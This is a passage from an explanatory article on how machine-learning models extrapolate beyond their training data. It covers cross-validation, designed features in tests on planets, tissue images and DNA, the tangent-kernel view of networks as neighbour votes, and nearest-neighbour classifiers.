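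Cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data for testing, has the same weakness if all the data come from one range. For a sine function, Aguilar and colleagues used it to choose between periodic features, two sets of polynomial features and the raw input. They selected the periodic features in 81.3% of 300 trials and polynomials in the rest. When they instead tested each option on data just beyond the training range, they selected the periodic features every time.

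A practitioner could do the same by holding back the outermost examples instead of random ones. Moving the edge from *x* = 3 to *x* = 4 increases the largest gap between the circle and the parabola from 0.1 to 0.4. The method can't help when the candidate boundaries diverge only beyond the outermost examples.

### Designed features in new conditions

Good features still need a suitable model. Aguilar and colleagues predicted the orbital periods of planets from the size of the orbit and the mass of the star. They trained on 1,881 planets that orbit within half the Earth-Sun distance of their star, and tested on 481 planets further out. Kepler's third law is linear in the logarithms of these quantities, so a straight line is the correct continuation. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8% on the outer planets. A neural network trained on the same logarithms didn't continue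 along that line, and its error was 60.9%. With the raw numbers, its error was 79.0%.

In their test on medical images, a ResNet-18 learned to classify small images of stained tissue from three hospitals as tumour or normal. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random tumour image higher than a random normal one, was 0.998 on images from the same hospitals and 0.754 on images from another hospital, where the staining looked different. The researchers then used a physical model of how dyes absorb light to recolour every image to match one training image. This raised the AUC at the new hospital to 0.984.

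The correction moved the new images back towards the training data, reducing the average distance between their colours and those of the training images from 3.0 standard deviations to 0.4. The classifier no longer had to extrapolate far, so the improvement is weak evidence about how the boundary continues. Knowledge of dyes wasn't essential, since standardising the colour channels of each image separately gave an AUC of 0.987. A random colour transformation lowered the AUC to 0.631.

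Aguilar and colleagues also trained small transformers to recognise protein-coding stretches of yeast DNA, and tested them on five other organisms. With two standard position encodings, the AUC ranged from 0.445 to 0.824. With features based on the genetic code, such as its three-letter period, it ranged from 0.750 to 0.960. But these features also raised the AUC on yeast itself, from at most 0.776 to 0.962, so part of the gain is not due to better extrapolation. The lowest result with these features was for the tuberculosis bacterium, whose DNA composition is least like yeast's.

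Aguilar and colleagues tested whether networks can find such features during training, using sequences whose correct labels repeat with a fixed period. Three kinds of network, including a transformer, had average errors of at most about 0.2% at positions beyond the training range when they received features with exactly that period. With every alternative, including periodic features whose frequency the network could adjust, the errors ranged from about 5.5% to 99%, while guessing would give 99.6%. The networks with adjustable frequencies could represent the right feature, but training evidently did not find it.

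### Neighbours in learned features

Most image classifiers have to learn their features from pixels. A formula that Domingos published in 2020 expresses what such a network does with a new input *x* in terms of its *N* training examples:

$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) + \int_0^T \Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i(t)\,K_t(x_i, x)\Big]\,dt$$

Here $f_t$ is the network's output at time *t* of training, $K_t$ is the tangent kernel at that time, and $r_i(t)$ is how quickly the loss on example *i* falls as the network's output for that example rises. The final output is the initial output plus a contribution from every training example. An example contributes more when its kernel value with the new input is larger. The network therefore resembles a weighted vote among neighbours, except that the measure of closeness changes during training.

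Guo and colleagues extended this formula to common training algorithms that use random batches of examples. They illustrated it with one class on a circle of radius 1 and another inside a slightly smaller disc. The 100 training points closest to a given point in the plane often include both classes, but after training, the 100 closest according to the tangent kernel mostly share that point's class.

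To see whether these learned similarities hold for a new kind of input, a convolutional network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits was tested on printed digits. It recognised 0 to 5 and 8 relatively well, but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9. Accuracy was higher where the kernel rated the printed images as more similar to the handwritten ones. The network's measure of closeness therefore carried over to only some digits. The test used ten images per digit, so a single image changes a digit's accuracy by ten percentage points. The theory also assumes smooth activation functions, whereas this network uses ReLU.

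In another experiment, a network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 separated those digits clearly in its gradient features, but the digits 5 to 9 did not form distinct groups. No boundary of any shape could easily separate the new digits in those features.

The choice of features also strongly affects the accuracy of an explicit nearest-neighbour classifier. *Skin Lesion Phenotyping via Nested Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, a 2025 paper, compares such classifiers on four collections of skin images, using features from different pre-trained networks. Average accuracy ranged from 74.4% to 85.4% across eight existing networks. On the PH2 collection, it ranged from 62.5% to 95.0%. The PH2 figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test set of only 40 images. The comparison measures how well the features group lesions of the same class, so it is only indirect evidence about accuracy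 on images from a new source.

Features can help a classifier handle data from a new source by ignoring whatever has changed, but then the distance to the nearest training example won't show the change. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves that if new inputs differ from the training data almost entirely in directions the features discard, the distribution of nearest-neighbour distances barely changes. This is harmless if the discarded directions are irrelevant to the label. Otherwise, the classifier can be wrong with no sign that the input is unusual.

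In the four-point example, the hidden units of the two-unit network compute ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*), so they discard the height *y*. A nearest-neighbour classifier that uses these two features has the same boundaries as the network, at *x* = ±0.75, instead of the hourglass it produces from the raw coordinates. It labels (0, 100) red because, in these features, the point is at distance zero from the red training points.

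A network with hidden units ReLU(*y*) and ReLU(−*y*) could fit the four points just as well by predicting red wherever |*y*| is above 0.25. The input (1.5, 0.5) lies outside the diamond formed by the training points. It has the same features as a blue training point if the features keep only *x*, but the same features as a red one if they keep only *y*.
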